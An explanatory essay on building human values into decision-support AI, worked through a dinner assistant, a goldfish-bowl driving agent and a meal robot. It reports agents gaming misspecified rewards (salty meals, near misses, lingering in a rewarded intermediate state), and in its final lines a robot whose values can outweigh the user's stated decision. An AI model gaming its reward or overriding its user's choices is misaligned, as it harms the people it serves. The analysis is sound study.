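# Building human values into AI systems that support decisions

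## Values, preferences and delegated decisions

Value alignment is the branch of artificial intelligence research that aims to make software act according to human values. Much of the work deals with decision-support systems, which are programs that rank, recommend or make choices for a person who remains responsible for them. Such a program may plan a car journey, prioritize patients for treatment or pick a meal, and it has to trade one thing people care about against another. The builders of these systems take theories of what values are from psychology and methods for quantifying outcomes from economics. The terms from these fields overlap, and researchers often confuse them.

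Suppose an assistant has to order dinner for a woman of eighty who lives alone. Her doctor wants her to eat less salt. She likes beef stew, has eaten it on most Fridays for forty years, and today is Friday. The restaurant that sells the stew also sells a low-salt vegetable soup.

Health and pleasure are both values here, since they are general standards by which she could judge a holiday or a flat as well as a meal. Her preference for stew over soup this evening is narrower because it ranks particular options. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2026) reviews 172 papers and finds that researchers use "value", "goal" and "preference" interchangeably. It suggests separating the three by how abstract they are. A goal is the form a value takes in a given context, such as keeping today's salt under five grams, and a preference ranks options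 in light of both goals and values. A norm is a rule about a specific kind of act, such as "no meat on Fridays in Lent", which would rule out the stew without any weighing.

Working backwards through these levels is risky. She might order the soup for her health, but she might also order it because she has a sore tooth or little money. Schwartz (2023) gives a political example in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*. Someone who picks "protecting freedom of speech" as a country's most important goal is presumably open-minded and tolerant, but could also be an intolerant member of a fringe group who fears government control. Several values can lie behind any one opinion, so Schwartz calls it hazardous to infer a person's priorities from single answers. The same hazard applies when software infers people's values from their choices.

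### Schwartz's theory of basic values

Most of the papers that McKinlay and colleagues reviewed take their idea of a value from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. His *Basic Human Values* defines values as "desirable, trans-situational goals, varying in importance" that guide people's lives. He derives ten values from three requirements he considers universal: people must meet their bodily needs, coordinate with one another, and keep their groups alive. He includes conformity, for instance, because groups fall apart unless their members restrain impulses that would hurt others.

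| Value | What it aims at |
|---|---|
| Self-direction | Thinking and choosing for oneself |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty, challenge |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself |
| Achievement | Success by the standards of one's society |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources |
| Security | Safety and stability, for oneself and for society |
| Conformity | Not upsetting others or breaking their expectations |
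| Tradition | Keeping the customs of a culture or religion |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one is close to |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people, and of nature |

The order matters because Schwartz arranges the list in a circle, with universalism next to self-direction. (Conformity and tradition share a single wedge, with tradition on the outside.) Neighbouring values have similar motives, so an act that serves one tends to serve the other. Achievement and power are neighbours, for example, because seeking success also tends to raise one's standing. Values on opposite sides of the circle conflict. Chasing novelty erodes old customs, and pursuing one's own success gets in the way of helping people who need it. The two broad oppositions are between openness to change and conservation, by which Schwartz means order, self-restraint and keeping things as they are, and between self-enhancement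 and concern for others. Hedonism belongs partly to openness and partly to self-enhancement.

Schwartz claims that people everywhere recognise these ten values and experience the same conflicts among them, but rank them differently, sometimes very differently, and so have different value systems. Samples from 67 nations support the shared structure. Researchers in 18 countries added items they thought the questionnaire had missed, and these fell under the existing ten values, though Schwartz grants that no test could prove the list complete. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) later divided the same circle into 19 narrower values. The narrower values are harder to measure, and when Schwartz and Cieciuch tested a questionnaire on 53,472 people in *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, it measured 15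 of the 19 reliably in the vast majority of groups.

Using the 2012 paper, we can place the dinner on the circle. Staying healthy comes under personal security, pleasure under hedonism, making one's own decisions under self-direction, and the Friday habit under tradition. Schwartz (2022), in *Understanding values*, names tradition against hedonism as a nearly universal conflict, yet the stew serves both. This doesn't refute the theory, because the circle summarises how people's ratings of many values relate to each other and can't be used to judge a particular dish. Tzeng and Dignum (2025), in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, regard the theory as a good starting point but make the same complaint about its use in software. They give the example of a polluting factory that brings jobs, which one person defends and another opposes, both for the good of the community. A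 designer who adopts Schwartz's list still has to work out what each value means for menus, roads or patients.

Two further points in the theory bear on anyone building the assistant. Schwartz expects security, tradition and conformity to matter more with age, and hedonism to matter less, partly because duller senses give less pleasure. An assistant that filled in the woman's priorities from her date of birth would therefore lean towards soup. That may be right for the average eighty-year-old and quite wrong for someone who looks forward to her stew all week. Schwartz also observes that people do pursue competing values, only not in a single act; they do it at different times and in different settings. Soup on Thursday and stew on Friday is a perfectly sensible way to care about both health and pleasure, and an assistant that judged each dinner separately would miss it. (Some agents deal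 with this by keeping a "value state", a running number for how far each value is satisfied at present.)

### Scores, rewards and plans

Economists usually represent what a person wants with a utility function, a numerical score for how good each outcome is for that person. A simple way to build one out of values is the weighted sum. Score every option on every value, multiply each score by a weight for how much that value matters, and add up:

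U(option) = w₁ × health + w₂ × pleasure

Suppose the soup scores 9 out of 10 for health and 4 for pleasure, while the stew scores 3 and 9. If health has a weight of 0.6 and pleasure 0.4, the soup gets 5.4 + 1.6 = 7.0 and the stew gets 1.8 + 3.6 = 5.4. If the weights are swapped, the stew wins by 6.6 to 6.0. The stew scores higher whenever the weight on health is below about 0.45. Somebody has to choose that weight, because the arithmetic doesn't determine it.

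When outcomes are uncertain, the standard rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is calculated by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Suppose, with the first set of weights, that the soup sells out on two Fridays in five and the restaurant then sends a substitute with a utility of only 2. Ordering soup now has an expected utility of 0.6 × 7.0 + 0.4 × 2.0 = 5.0. The stew is certain to arrive and has a utility of 5.4, so stew is the right order under this rule, even though soup would be the better dinner. Utility need not be proportional to money or any other quantity. *One and the same?* (Scharfbillig, Cieciuch and Davidov, 2024) gives the example of choosing between $100 for certain and an even chance of $50 or $150. The average payout is the same, but a risk-averse person tends to take the certain $100.

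A reward function resembles a person's utility function, but it is the score that an artificial agent is built to maximise, usually summed over a series of steps. A developer writes it or trains it from data. If the developer gives the dinner assistant one point for every meal the woman finishes, the assistant will learn to order salty food. Her utility hasn't changed, and the agent is maximising its reward as designed. Researchers have proposed conditions for closing the gap between reward and utility, including structural value alignment, which concerns the features the reward covers, and functional value alignment, which concerns whether the agent picks what its user would pick.

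*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that an ordinary reward function scores one state and one action at a time, so it cannot easily express wishes that stretch over time, such as keeping a promise. An agent can honour a wish like "stew on Friday because it was soup all week" only if the designer has included the week's meals in the agent's description of the current state.

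A BDI agent is a program organised around beliefs, desires and intentions rather than a score to maximise. Its beliefs are its picture of the world (it is Friday, the restaurant is open), its desires are goals (dinner by seven), and its intentions are the plans it has committed to. To meet a goal, the agent searches a library of ready-made plans, discards those that its beliefs rule out, commits to one of the rest and carries it out, meeting smaller goals on the way. If a step fails, it can try another plan. A goal-plan tree is a diagram of these options. The treatment of intentions as partial plans goes back to the philosopher Michael Bratman, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list it among the formalisms that may suit human intentions better than a reward function does. Values can guide the agent's choice wherever more than one plan would reach the goal.

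### Preferences as a stand-in for values

Much alignment work aims at people's preferences rather than their values. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chatbots, has people compare pairs of answers and fits a reward function to their choices. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think preferences are the wrong foundation. Mathematically, a preference is only an ordering of two options. It may represent what someone is disposed to choose, what they like, or what they judge best all things considered, but in each case it leaves out their reasons. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore call the concept "thin", in contrast to thick concepts such as health or beauty, which describe a thing as well as praising it.

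An assistant that knows what a person prefers, but not why, can't reliably predict what she will prefer when the options change. Suppose the assistant knows that the woman prefers stew to soup, and the restaurant adds a low-salt stew and a spicy curry. If she chose the old stew for its taste, she might like the curry more. If she chose it because stew is the customary Friday meal, she would not want the curry, but the low-salt stew might do. The recorded preference fits both reasons equally well. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values. On that account, a system has to model the reasons and values behind her last preference to predict her next one.

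A defender of utility functions can reasonably reply that the values can go inside the function, as they do in the weighted sum. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that this reply has considerable merit, but they still object that a single score assumes a person can always trade one value off against another. They give the example of someone choosing between a democratic country where they risk severe poverty and a country that offers material security but no political freedom. Such a person may prefer neither option and yet not be indifferent. Slightly improving one option can reveal the difference. A free bread roll with the soup would settle the choice if the woman were indifferent between stew and soup, but not if she were unable to compare them. A utility function cannot represent this inability to compare, because it gives each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is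 larger.

One proposal models human decisions in three stages. A person first evaluates the options separately on each value, then combines the evaluations as far as possible, and then decides, perhaps with some comparisons still unresolved. The model is meant to describe people, and it is less clear how a designer should use it, because a system often has to act by a deadline whether or not the comparisons are resolved. The most practical lesson is probably that a system should detect when it can't compare the options any further and return the choice to the user.

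Some survey evidence weakly supports this. Scharfbillig and colleagues gave 212 people in Poland and 127 students in Cologne questionnaires on Schwartz's values and on what economists call preferences: willingness to take risks, trust, altruism and reciprocity. The two sets of answers correlated in the predicted directions, but only weakly or moderately. These were convenience samples, and willingness to take risks is a general disposition, which is different from preferring one dinner to another. Still, the result suggests that researchers need to measure values and preferences separately.

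Preferences can still help to reveal people's values, but they shouldn't be the only evidence. People find it easier to compare two options than to state their values, and Schwartz notes that values rarely become conscious in everyday decisions until they conflict. McKinlay and colleagues describe an experiment by Siebert and colleagues that estimated people's value rankings from the motivations they stated and the choices they made. Using both worked slightly better than using the motivations alone.

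### Who decides, and for whom

An assistant that understood the woman's values could still play different roles in choosing her meal. It might advise her, listing the stew and the soup with their salt content and leaving her to pick. It might decide subject to her approval, putting soup in the basket and waiting for her to confirm. Or it might decide alone and place the order, so that she finds out what she is eating when it arrives. Only the last is delegation in the full sense. The assistant could use the same weights in all three cases, but the cases differ in who can catch a mistake. Even advice involves a judgement about values, since someone has to decide which dish to list first and which facts to show beside it.

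Economists study this arrangement as the principal-agent problem, where a principal (here, the user) hands a task to an agent. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, applies it to AI and stresses that an agent with exactly the right objective can still go wrong if it and its principal know different things. The woman's approval means little, for example, if she confirms a soup without seeing that the kitchen has changed the recipe. Strict obedience can also fail. McKinlay and colleagues cite work by Milli and colleagues in which agents that served a person's underlying preferences did better than strictly obedient ones when the person gave imperfect orders. This supports giving a system some independence, but only if it has read the person correctly.

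Another question is whose interests count. The woman is the user, but her daughter may be paying and the courier has to cycle through the rain. LaCroix counts both the people on whose behalf a system acts and the people it affects as possible principals. He argues that a transparent, high-performing system can still be misaligned if it serves one group at the expense of others, so he prefers to ask whether a system is "aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost". This is a minor matter when ordering dinner, but it is the main difficulty in allocating a donated kidney, which can go to only one patient. McKinlay and colleagues found that most papers considered alignment between just two agents, and they sharply criticised how few tried to combine several people's utility functions. Any rule for combining them favours somebody, so choosing the rule is itself a decision about values.

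Their own definition of value alignment, first circulated in a 2025 preprint, tries to cover all of this. They call it "an ongoing process between humans and autonomous agents" that aims to express abstract values and put them into practice in varied contexts. The process has to cope with the cognitive limits of both people and machines, and balance the conflicting ethical and political demands that different groups' values create. It has two parts. In the first, people and developers identify values and turn them into something a system can act on. In the second, called calibration, they detect misalignment and correct it as people and circumstances change. The definition rests on a search that ended in November 2023, before most work on large language models, and a single researcher did the coding. It also explains what alignment involves better than how to tell when a system has achieved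 it, so it is too general for a user deciding whether to trust the dinner assistant tonight.

For the assistant, as for a driving agent or a triage system, that involves five questions. Does it act on the woman's values, her doctor's, or those of whoever wrote the software? Did the developers obtain them by asking her, by watching her choose, or by consulting an expert or a theory? Does the system store them as weights, rankings, rules or written reasons? How do they determine what it orders? And how was it tested? McKinlay and colleagues found that most evaluations relied on simulations or theoretical proofs, usually in scenarios invented by the researchers who ran the evaluation. In one, an agent had to learn to throw rubbish towards a bin and not into another agent's path, a task with only one answer that people could reasonably defend, whatever their values.

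## A driving agent whose reward is matched to its user's utility

One way to make delegation safe is to build the agent's reward from the user's own utility. Shapiro and Shachter (2002), in *User-agent value alignment*, worked out when this is possible. They started from the principal-agent problem, which they describe as "delegation in the absence of trust", and added that a person and a program often lack a shared description of the task, because the program has only a few sensors and actions. An employer and a salesman may want different things, but both know what a sale is, so the employer can pay a commission on each one.

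A passenger is riding to the airport in a self-driving car with a goldfish bowl on her lap. She wants to catch her flight and keep the water in the bowl. The car can't measure either goal directly, but it can measure speeds and distances, and it can speed up, slow down or change lanes. Even a developer who knew exactly what she wanted would have to express it in quantities the car can measure.

Shapiro and Gervasio's *Adaptive Interfaces for Value-Driven Agents* summarises the solution, which uses two conditions. Structural value alignment holds when the agent can affect the user's utility only through features that its reward also covers. Functional value alignment holds when the agent always chooses the action its user would prefer. If structural alignment holds, a developer can produce functional alignment by choosing the right numbers for the reward.

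### From the user's utility to the agent's reward

Let a be the car's action, x the features its reward covers, and U the passenger's utility. Structural alignment is a statement of conditional independence: once we know x, learning a tells us nothing more about U. In symbols,

E[U | x, a] = E[U | x]

where E[U | x] is the utility to expect, on average, when the features take the values x. The features don't have to be things the passenger cares about. She has no opinion on lane changes as such, but the number of lane changes can stand in for the fish and the flight if it carries all the information that the car's driving gives about them.

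The developer then sets the reward for each x equal to the passenger's expected utility, R(x) = E[U | x]. The car now picks what she would pick, for the following reasons:

1. The car rates an action by its expected reward, E[R | a] = Σ P(x | a) R(x), where P(x | a) is the probability that the action leads to x.
2. Since R(x) = E[U | x], this sum equals Σ P(x | a) E[U | x].
3. Structural alignment lets us replace E[U | x] with E[U | x, a], which gives Σ P(x | a) E[U | x, a].
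4. That sum is the expected utility of the action, E[U | a], because it averages her utility over everything the action might lead to.

For every action, the car's expected reward therefore equals the passenger's expected utility, so the same action maximises both. The proof uses one set of probabilities, P(x | a), for both the car and the passenger. If the car has learned from experience that the fast lane is often blocked, it may choose a lane that the passenger, who doesn't know this, would have rejected. It picks the lane she would prefer if she shared its forecasts.

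Suppose that arriving on time is worth 10 to the user, that a spilled bowl is worth −15, and that the car's reward depends only on the number of lane changes. With two lane changes, she has a 0.9 chance of being on time and a 0.4 chance of a spill, so her expected utility is 9 − 6 = 3. With no lane changes, she has a 0.6 chance of being on time and a 0.05 chance of a spill, so her expected utility is 6 − 0.75 = 5.25. The developer enters 3 and 5.25 as the rewards, and the car stays in its lane, as she would want.

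Now suppose the car can also stay in its lane and brake hard. She is as likely to be on time as before, but the chance of a spill rises to 0.5, so her expected utility is 6 − 7.5 = −1.5. The car's reward doesn't cover braking, so it still scores this as a journey without lane changes.

| Way of driving | Chance of being on time | Chance of a spill | Passenger's expected utility | Car's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
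| Two lane changes | 0.9 | 0.4 | 3 | 3 |
| No lane changes, smooth | 0.6 | 0.05 | 5.25 | 5.25 |
| No lane changes, hard braking | 0.6 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 5.25 |

The car is indifferent between the best option and the worst. Structural alignment has failed, because two journeys with the same x can affect the fish differently. The developer has to add braking to the features, because adjusting the reward for journeys without lane changes can't fix the problem. If half of those journeys involved hard braking, their average utility would be 1.875. A car that used this average as the reward would change lanes twice for a reward of 3, although smooth driving in one lane was available and worth 5.25 to her.

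### Why suitable features always exist

Shapiro and Shachter prove that a sufficient set of features exists for any user and any agent. Let x be the complete record of what the car senses and does on a journey. The car affects the world only through its actions, which are all in the record. Knowing how the car chose those actions therefore tells someone who has the record nothing more about the fish, so structural alignment holds automatically.

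The car doesn't need to see the fish for this to work. If a certain record leaves a 30 percent chance that the bowl has tipped over, the reward for that record includes a 30 percent chance of losing 15. Shapiro and Gervasio call the result the "be all you can be" guarantee: the agent will do everything it can for its user, and the user knows this before the agent starts to learn.

An aligned agent does everything it can for its user, but that may be very little. A car that can't detect potholes could satisfy both conditions and still spill a lot of water, because it lacks the information to do better. Alignment in this sense is separate from competence, and a passenger choosing between two aligned cars would want to know which had the better sensors. Shapiro and Shachter end with distinctions that let users rank agents by how well they can expect each one to behave.

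### One driving program with four rewards

Shapiro and others explored these ideas in Icarus, a programming language for agents that learn. An Icarus program consists of plans, and each plan can have an objective, requirements that must hold before the agent acts, and alternative means of reaching the objective. The agent runs through its program from the top on every cycle, so it can respond at once when traffic changes.

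The driving program handles situations in a fixed order of priority. If a collision is imminent, the car brakes hard. If there is a slower car ahead in its lane, it may keep its speed, slow down, move left or move right, but not speed up. If nothing is in the way, it adjusts towards its target speed. If it is already at that speed and a faster car is approaching from behind, it chooses among several reactions. Otherwise, it cruises.

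Rewards matter only where the program leaves the car a choice. For each option, the car estimates the total future reward, counting later rewards for less. The estimate is a weighted sum of what the car currently observes, and the car learns the weights from experience. When it brakes to avoid trouble, for example, it updates its estimates for braking, for the plan of avoiding trouble and for the overall plan of driving.

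This design follows what Shapiro and Gervasio call the separation hypothesis, the principle that developers should "encode legal alternatives separately from preferences over those alternatives", much as a chess program has fixed rules for legal moves and a separate score for good ones. In *Separating Skills from Preference*, Shapiro and Langley (2002) tested the idea by giving the same driving program four different reward functions. The car drove on a simulated three-lane freeway, an endless loop with several hundred other cars and no exits.

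| Driver | What the reward function does | What the car learned |
|---|---|---|
| Airport | Penalises departures from the target speed | Followed other cars closely |
| Safe | Penalises short times to impact, ahead and behind | Kept the longest following distance and strayed furthest from its target speed |
| Goldfish | Penalises speeding up, slowing down and changing lanes | Kept the shortest following distance and cut in front of faster cars least often |
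| Reckless | Rewards short times to impact and penalises departures from the target speed | Sought out near misses |

Some of these habits are hard to predict from the rewards. The safe driver, whose reward had no term for speed, strayed furthest from its target speed because it kept adjusting to avoid other cars. The goldfish driver tailgated. Shapiro and Gervasio explain this as a cruise-control effect, in which a driver that resists changing speed tends to creep up on the car in front.

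A passenger with a real fishbowl might dislike that, since a car that follows closely is more likely to need its emergency brake. The researchers wrote all four rewards themselves to sketch types of driver, and didn't ask any passengers how bad a near miss or a late arrival would be for them. So the experiment is good evidence that changing the reward can change the driving style without changing the program, but it doesn't test whether a developer can match a reward to a real person's utility.

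The fixed program also contains values, because its programmer decided what the car may never do. It stops the reckless driver from ramming the car in front, however much reward a collision would bring. This partly answers Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' complaint that expected utility theory doesn't specify which preferences are acceptable. A car perfectly aligned with a thrill-seeking passenger would endanger everyone else on the road. In Icarus, the programmer can rule out the worst of this behavior before the passenger's preferences are considered, but can also overrule a reasonable passenger in the same way.

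Restricting the choices also made learning about a hundred times faster. Shapiro, Langley and Shachter (2001) compared the structured program with a "flat" one that allowed every feasible action in every situation. The flat version had over 20,000 state-action pairs (combinations of a situation and an action) to evaluate, and the structured version had 24. The researchers expected the structured agent to learn faster but end up with less reward, since it had fewer ways of driving to choose from. It was still earning more reward after 250,000 steps, though the flat agent should at least have caught up given unlimited time. The practical gain came from the driving knowledge that a person had written into the 24 pairs, and a developer in a less familiar domain might lack such knowledge.

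### Learning a user's weights from their choices

In the Icarus work, the passenger's utility came from assessments that designers would carry out before the agent started. Related programs, called adaptive interfaces, instead learned what a person wanted from the choices the person made while using them. One of these, INCA (the Interactive Crisis Assistant), helped people schedule the response to spills and fires involving hazardous materials.

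*Evaluating Computational Assistance for Crisis Response* (Iba, Gervasio and colleagues, 1998) describes a simulated world built for INCA, with 50 classes of material, 49 possible actions and 25 types of resource, such as fire engines and dry sand. An official handbook for first responders determines which actions are legal. For example, someone fighting a fire in a flammable, toxic solid may use carbon dioxide but not water. INCA finds a similar past incident, removes any actions that would be illegal in the new incident, adds those that have become legal, and shows the user the resulting schedule. The user can then add or delete jobs, move them, change their length or switch them to other resources. As in Icarus, the user's preferences affect only the choice among permitted options.

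People working with INCA produced schedules faster than people who started from scratch, and the schedules were just as good. The researchers measured quality by how much a schedule reduced damage in the simulator. They recognised that different people might judge the same schedule by different standards, and the next version of INCA tried to learn those standards.

In that version, described in *Learning User Evaluation Functions for Adaptive Scheduling Assistance* (Gervasio, Iba and Langley, 1999), the program scores each schedule with a weighted sum of its attributes. It offers several candidates, the user picks one to develop further, and the cycle repeats until the user is satisfied. The program treats each pick as a sign that the user prefers that schedule to the others on the screen. If it had ranked any of the others higher, it adjusts its weights using a variant of the perceptron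 algorithm, an old and simple method of learning from mistakes.

Suppose INCA scores schedules on fire control and on protecting health, with a weight of 1 on each. Schedule A scores 6 and 3, for a total of 9, and schedule B scores 4 and 4, for a total of 8. The user picks B. In its basic form, the algorithm subtracts A's scores from B's, which gives −2 and +1, and adds a fraction of these differences to the weights. If the fraction is one quarter, the weights become 0.5 for fire control and 1.25 for health. B now scores 7 and A scores 6.75, so INCA ranks B above A, as the user did.

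Researchers tested this learning method with four types of synthetic user, programs with known preferences that gave INCA different amounts of guidance. Langley reports in *Adaptive User Interfaces for Personalized Services* that across the INCA studies, which mixed human and synthetic subjects, the program got better at predicting choices over time. It learned faster from users who gave detailed instructions than from those who gave general ones. Weighted sums also gave useful predictions for users whose preferences didn't take that form. Synthetic users are convenient because researchers know their preferences in advance, but they are also more consistent than people handling a real emergency.

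Langley's group had better evidence from people in a simpler task. Its Adaptive Route Advisor learned drivers' preferences from their choices between pairs of routes. In experiments with 24 people, the advisor's predictions improved quickly, and a model of one person's preferences predicted that person's choices better than a general model did, even when the general model had more data. But as with the woman's order of stew, we can't tell from a driver's choice of route why they made it.

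Shapiro and Gervasio planned to combine the two lines of work in an automated limousine, which they hadn't yet built. The passenger would call out "Slow down!" when she disagreed with the car. If slowing down was permitted, the car would obey and raise its estimate for slowing down, relative to cruising, in similar situations. They predicted that the passenger's corrections would become less frequent, then level off once the car was driving as well as its permitted skills allowed.

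### The cost of assessing utility

Although suitable features provably always exist, the method can require too many judgements to be practical. If the developer describes a journey with n yes-or-no features, the passenger has to supply an expected utility for each of the 2ⁿ possible descriptions. Ten features require 1,024 judgements and twenty require more than a million. The complete record of a journey, which the proof relies on, would require far more. The Icarus car has six basic actions, so ten steps of driving allow about 60 million action sequences, before counting anything the car might see.

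Shapiro and Gervasio acknowledge that the assessment can become very large unless the designer finds good stand-in features, and they were looking for ways to shrink it. With a weighted sum, twenty features would need only twenty weights. But a weighted sum assumes that each feature contributes the same amount whatever the others are, which isn't true of the fishbowl. Once a lane change has emptied the bowl, hard braking can't empty it again, so adding the two penalties would count one spill twice.

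The passenger may also give wrong answers. To say what two lane changes are worth, she has to know how much she would mind a spill and how likely the lane changes are to cause one. Suppose she is right about the first but thinks the chance of a spill is 0.1 when it is really 0.4. She would value two lane changes at 9 − 1.5 = 7.5, above the 5.25 for staying in lane. The car would follow her instructions exactly and change lanes, and her expected utility would be 3. The proof does not rule this out, because it takes E[U | x] as given.

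Specialists have trouble with such judgements too. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) applies eight simple sanity checks to published reward functions for self-driving cars and finds flaws in nearly all of them. The researchers who designed those functions had far more time and expertise than a passenger would. These flaws suggest that the theorem's starting point, a reward equal to the user's true expected utility, is much harder to reach than the algebra makes it seem, though they don't refute the theorem itself.

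### Rewards that leave something out

A developer may give up on a complete reward and include only the attributes that are easy to measure. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) identifies conditions under which the resulting agent eventually leaves its user worse off than with no agent, even if it serves most of the user's interests.

In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and always wants more of each. Resources are limited, so past some point, increasing one attribute means reducing another. The agent's reward covers only some of them. If the agent settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the reward ends up at its minimum, since any resources used for it could have increased the reward instead.

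Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that recommends content. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Utility is highest, at 20, when each is 5. Suppose the reward covers only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. The agent maximises its reward by raising those two to about 7.1 each and reducing diversity and well-being to zero, which lowers utility to 14.1. In their simulation, which started from a site with high diversity and well-being, utility rose at first and then fell below its starting level. This happened whichever two attributes they put in the reward.

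Their main theorem gives the conditions under which the damage has no limit. Roughly, moving the world too far in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Diminishing returns tend to produce the first condition. At first, a little more revenue is worth a little less diversity, but each further gain in revenue matters less and does more harm. If the omitted attributes can't fall very far, the loss may be small, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that driving them to their minimum might not be a mistake.

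Under the theorem, a reward can leave out something the user cares about without causing harm. The car's reward has no term for fish, but it works as long as lane changes and braking serve as proxies for them. Harm arises when the agent can affect an attribute without changing any feature of the reward, a situation that structural alignment rules out.

One of the paper's remedies can be read as restoring that condition. If the agent keeps every omitted attribute at its starting level, it can affect the person only through the attributes in its reward, and any gain in a suitably chosen reward is a real gain. But it is hard to hold many attributes constant when nobody has listed them. The other remedy is for the person to keep revising the reward as the world changes. The website's designer could start rewarding diversity once the recommendations became monotonous. The limousine passenger's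 corrections would work similarly if she noticed the problem in time.

### Confusing reward with long-run value

A reward can also cover every relevant feature and still have the wrong numbers in it, because people tend to praise things for what they lead to. The passenger might say that being in the fast lane is worth 5, when all she means is that the fast lane will get her to the airport. If the car collects 5 points for every minute in the fast lane, it has a good reason never to take the exit. (The Icarus simulation couldn't have revealed this, since its freeway had no exits.)

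*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows how bad this mistake can be, using an example with three states. The common state gives a reward of 0, and an agent that tries to leave it usually has to wait a long time. The agent then moves to an intermediate state, where it loses 1 per step and can stay indefinitely. The next state is the goal, which gives a large reward M and then returns the agent to the common state. The best policy is to keep moving, accepting the small loss each time to reach the goal.

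Suppose M = 100 and a round trip lasts 102 steps, with one step in the intermediate state and one at the goal. The true reward is 99 per trip, or about 0.97 per step. Suppose the developer, knowing that the intermediate state leads to the goal, gives it a reward of 5 instead of −1. A round trip then earns the agent 105, or about 1.03 per step, but staying in the intermediate state earns 5 per step, so the agent stays there forever. Its true reward is then −1 per step, the worst result possible in this world. Marklund and colleagues prove that mixing reward even slightly with long-run value has this effect if the goal is valuable enough and hard enough to revisit.

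Learning the reward from people's choices can introduce the same error. A common method shows people pairs of short clips of behaviour and assumes that they judge each clip only by the rewards within it. People also consider what might happen after the clip ends. If they do so as Marklund and colleagues model it, and each clip is one step long, the method learns each state's long-run value and treats it as the reward. In the three-state example, this again produces the worst policy.

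INCA is less exposed to this problem because its users compared whole schedules, which left few later consequences for them to anticipate. The planned limousine might also have avoided it, because "Slow down!" would have changed the car's estimate of the long-run value of slowing down rather than adding a reward for each moment of going slowly. The passenger was probably commenting on that long-run value. The theorem covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect similar trouble wherever high-reward states are hard to revisit and an agent can easily linger in a state that is useful only as a step towards them, but they leave a general proof to future work.

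### When an imperfect agent is good enough

If exact alignment is this hard to achieve, the passenger needs to know when an imperfectly aligned car is still worth using. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) point out that people routinely delegate to imperfectly aligned agents. Investors, for example, use financial advisers who know more than they do, even though they would rather not pay the fees. Whether to delegate depends on how closely the agent's values match the user's, how accurate its beliefs are, and what they call its reach, the range of actions available to it.

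They find that a user would be willing to hand over any decision whatsoever only under extremely demanding conditions. Under their assumptions, she would have to adopt the agent's ranking of every pair of options if she learned exactly what it believed and valued. This requires near-perfect alignment as well as great trust in the agent's beliefs. Delegating a particular kind of decision requires much less.

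Their example is a bet on rain. A woman thinks there is a 50 percent chance of rain, and somebody will offer her a ticket that pays 1 if it rains, at a price she doesn't yet know. Her adviser shares her aims but is far too cautious. It puts the chance of rain at 60 percent when rain is certain, and at 40 percent when there will be none. If the ticket costs 0.9, the adviser will refuse it even when rain is certain, though she would buy it if she knew the adviser's forecast. She should still let the adviser decide, because she will never do worse that way, whatever the price. At 0.9 she would have refused the ticket herself. At 0.5 she could expect only to break even alone, whereas the adviser would buy only when it was going to rain and earn her 0.25 on average.

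The same reasoning applies to the car whose reward ignores braking. Suppose the passenger could drive herself, with a 0.5 chance of being on time and a 0.2 chance of a spill, for an expected utility of 5 − 3 = 2. The car drives smoothly on nine journeys out of ten and brakes hard on the tenth. Its expected utility is 0.9 × 5.25 − 0.1 × 1.5, or about 4.6, so she should take the car even though it isn't aligned with her. Driving herself would be better only if the car braked hard on more than about 48 percent of journeys. To make this comparison, she needs a rough idea of how often the car fails and how badly, which is much easier to get than a million judgements of expected utility.

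An agent with more options may also face different problems, which complicates the decision to delegate. A passenger who would never drive in heavy snow might let the car take her to the airport in a blizzard. She must then compare her own driving on the days she would have driven with the car's driving on all the days it would take her. The car might be the better driver in any given weather and still spill more water over a winter. Herrmann and colleagues therefore judge delegation by its expected result across all the situations each party would face. They assume that both parties hold consistent probabilities and maximise expected utility, which they admit is rarely true of people or neural networks.

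## A meal assistant that chooses plans by its user's values

A fixed reward like the driving agent's suits meals less well, because what someone needs from dinner depends partly on what they have eaten lately. *No Pizza for You* (Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues, 2017) describes a BDI agent that takes this into account when it orders and serves meals to an elderly person. For each of the user's values, the agent keeps a value state, which is a running measure of how well that value is currently satisfied. It gives more weight to values that have fallen behind.

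Programmers of BDI agents often settle in advance which plan an agent should try first, sometimes just by the order of the plans in a file. This works for an agent that does one kind of job, but a companion robot does many. Cranefield and colleagues give the example of a man who is trying to lose weight and eats a cake on his birthday. The cake is a reasonable exception, but he would still do better to walk to the shop than to drive. A rule about cake wouldn't cover that choice, because his concern for health affects how he travels as well as what he eats.

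### From values to plans

The design starts with a value tree. The robot's main value, supporting its user, is at the top. Three of Schwartz's broad groups of values come next: self-enhancement, conservation and self-transcendence (concern for other people and nature). Below these are four concrete values: following the user's decision, protecting the user's health, protecting the user's wealth, and protecting sustainability. Each of the four leads to a goal: a desired, healthy, cheap or sustainable meal. Every item serves the one above it, so the robot looks for a cheap meal to protect the user's wealth.

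"Following the user's decision", called "desire" in the calculations, is only one of four values, so the other three can outweigh what the user asks for.

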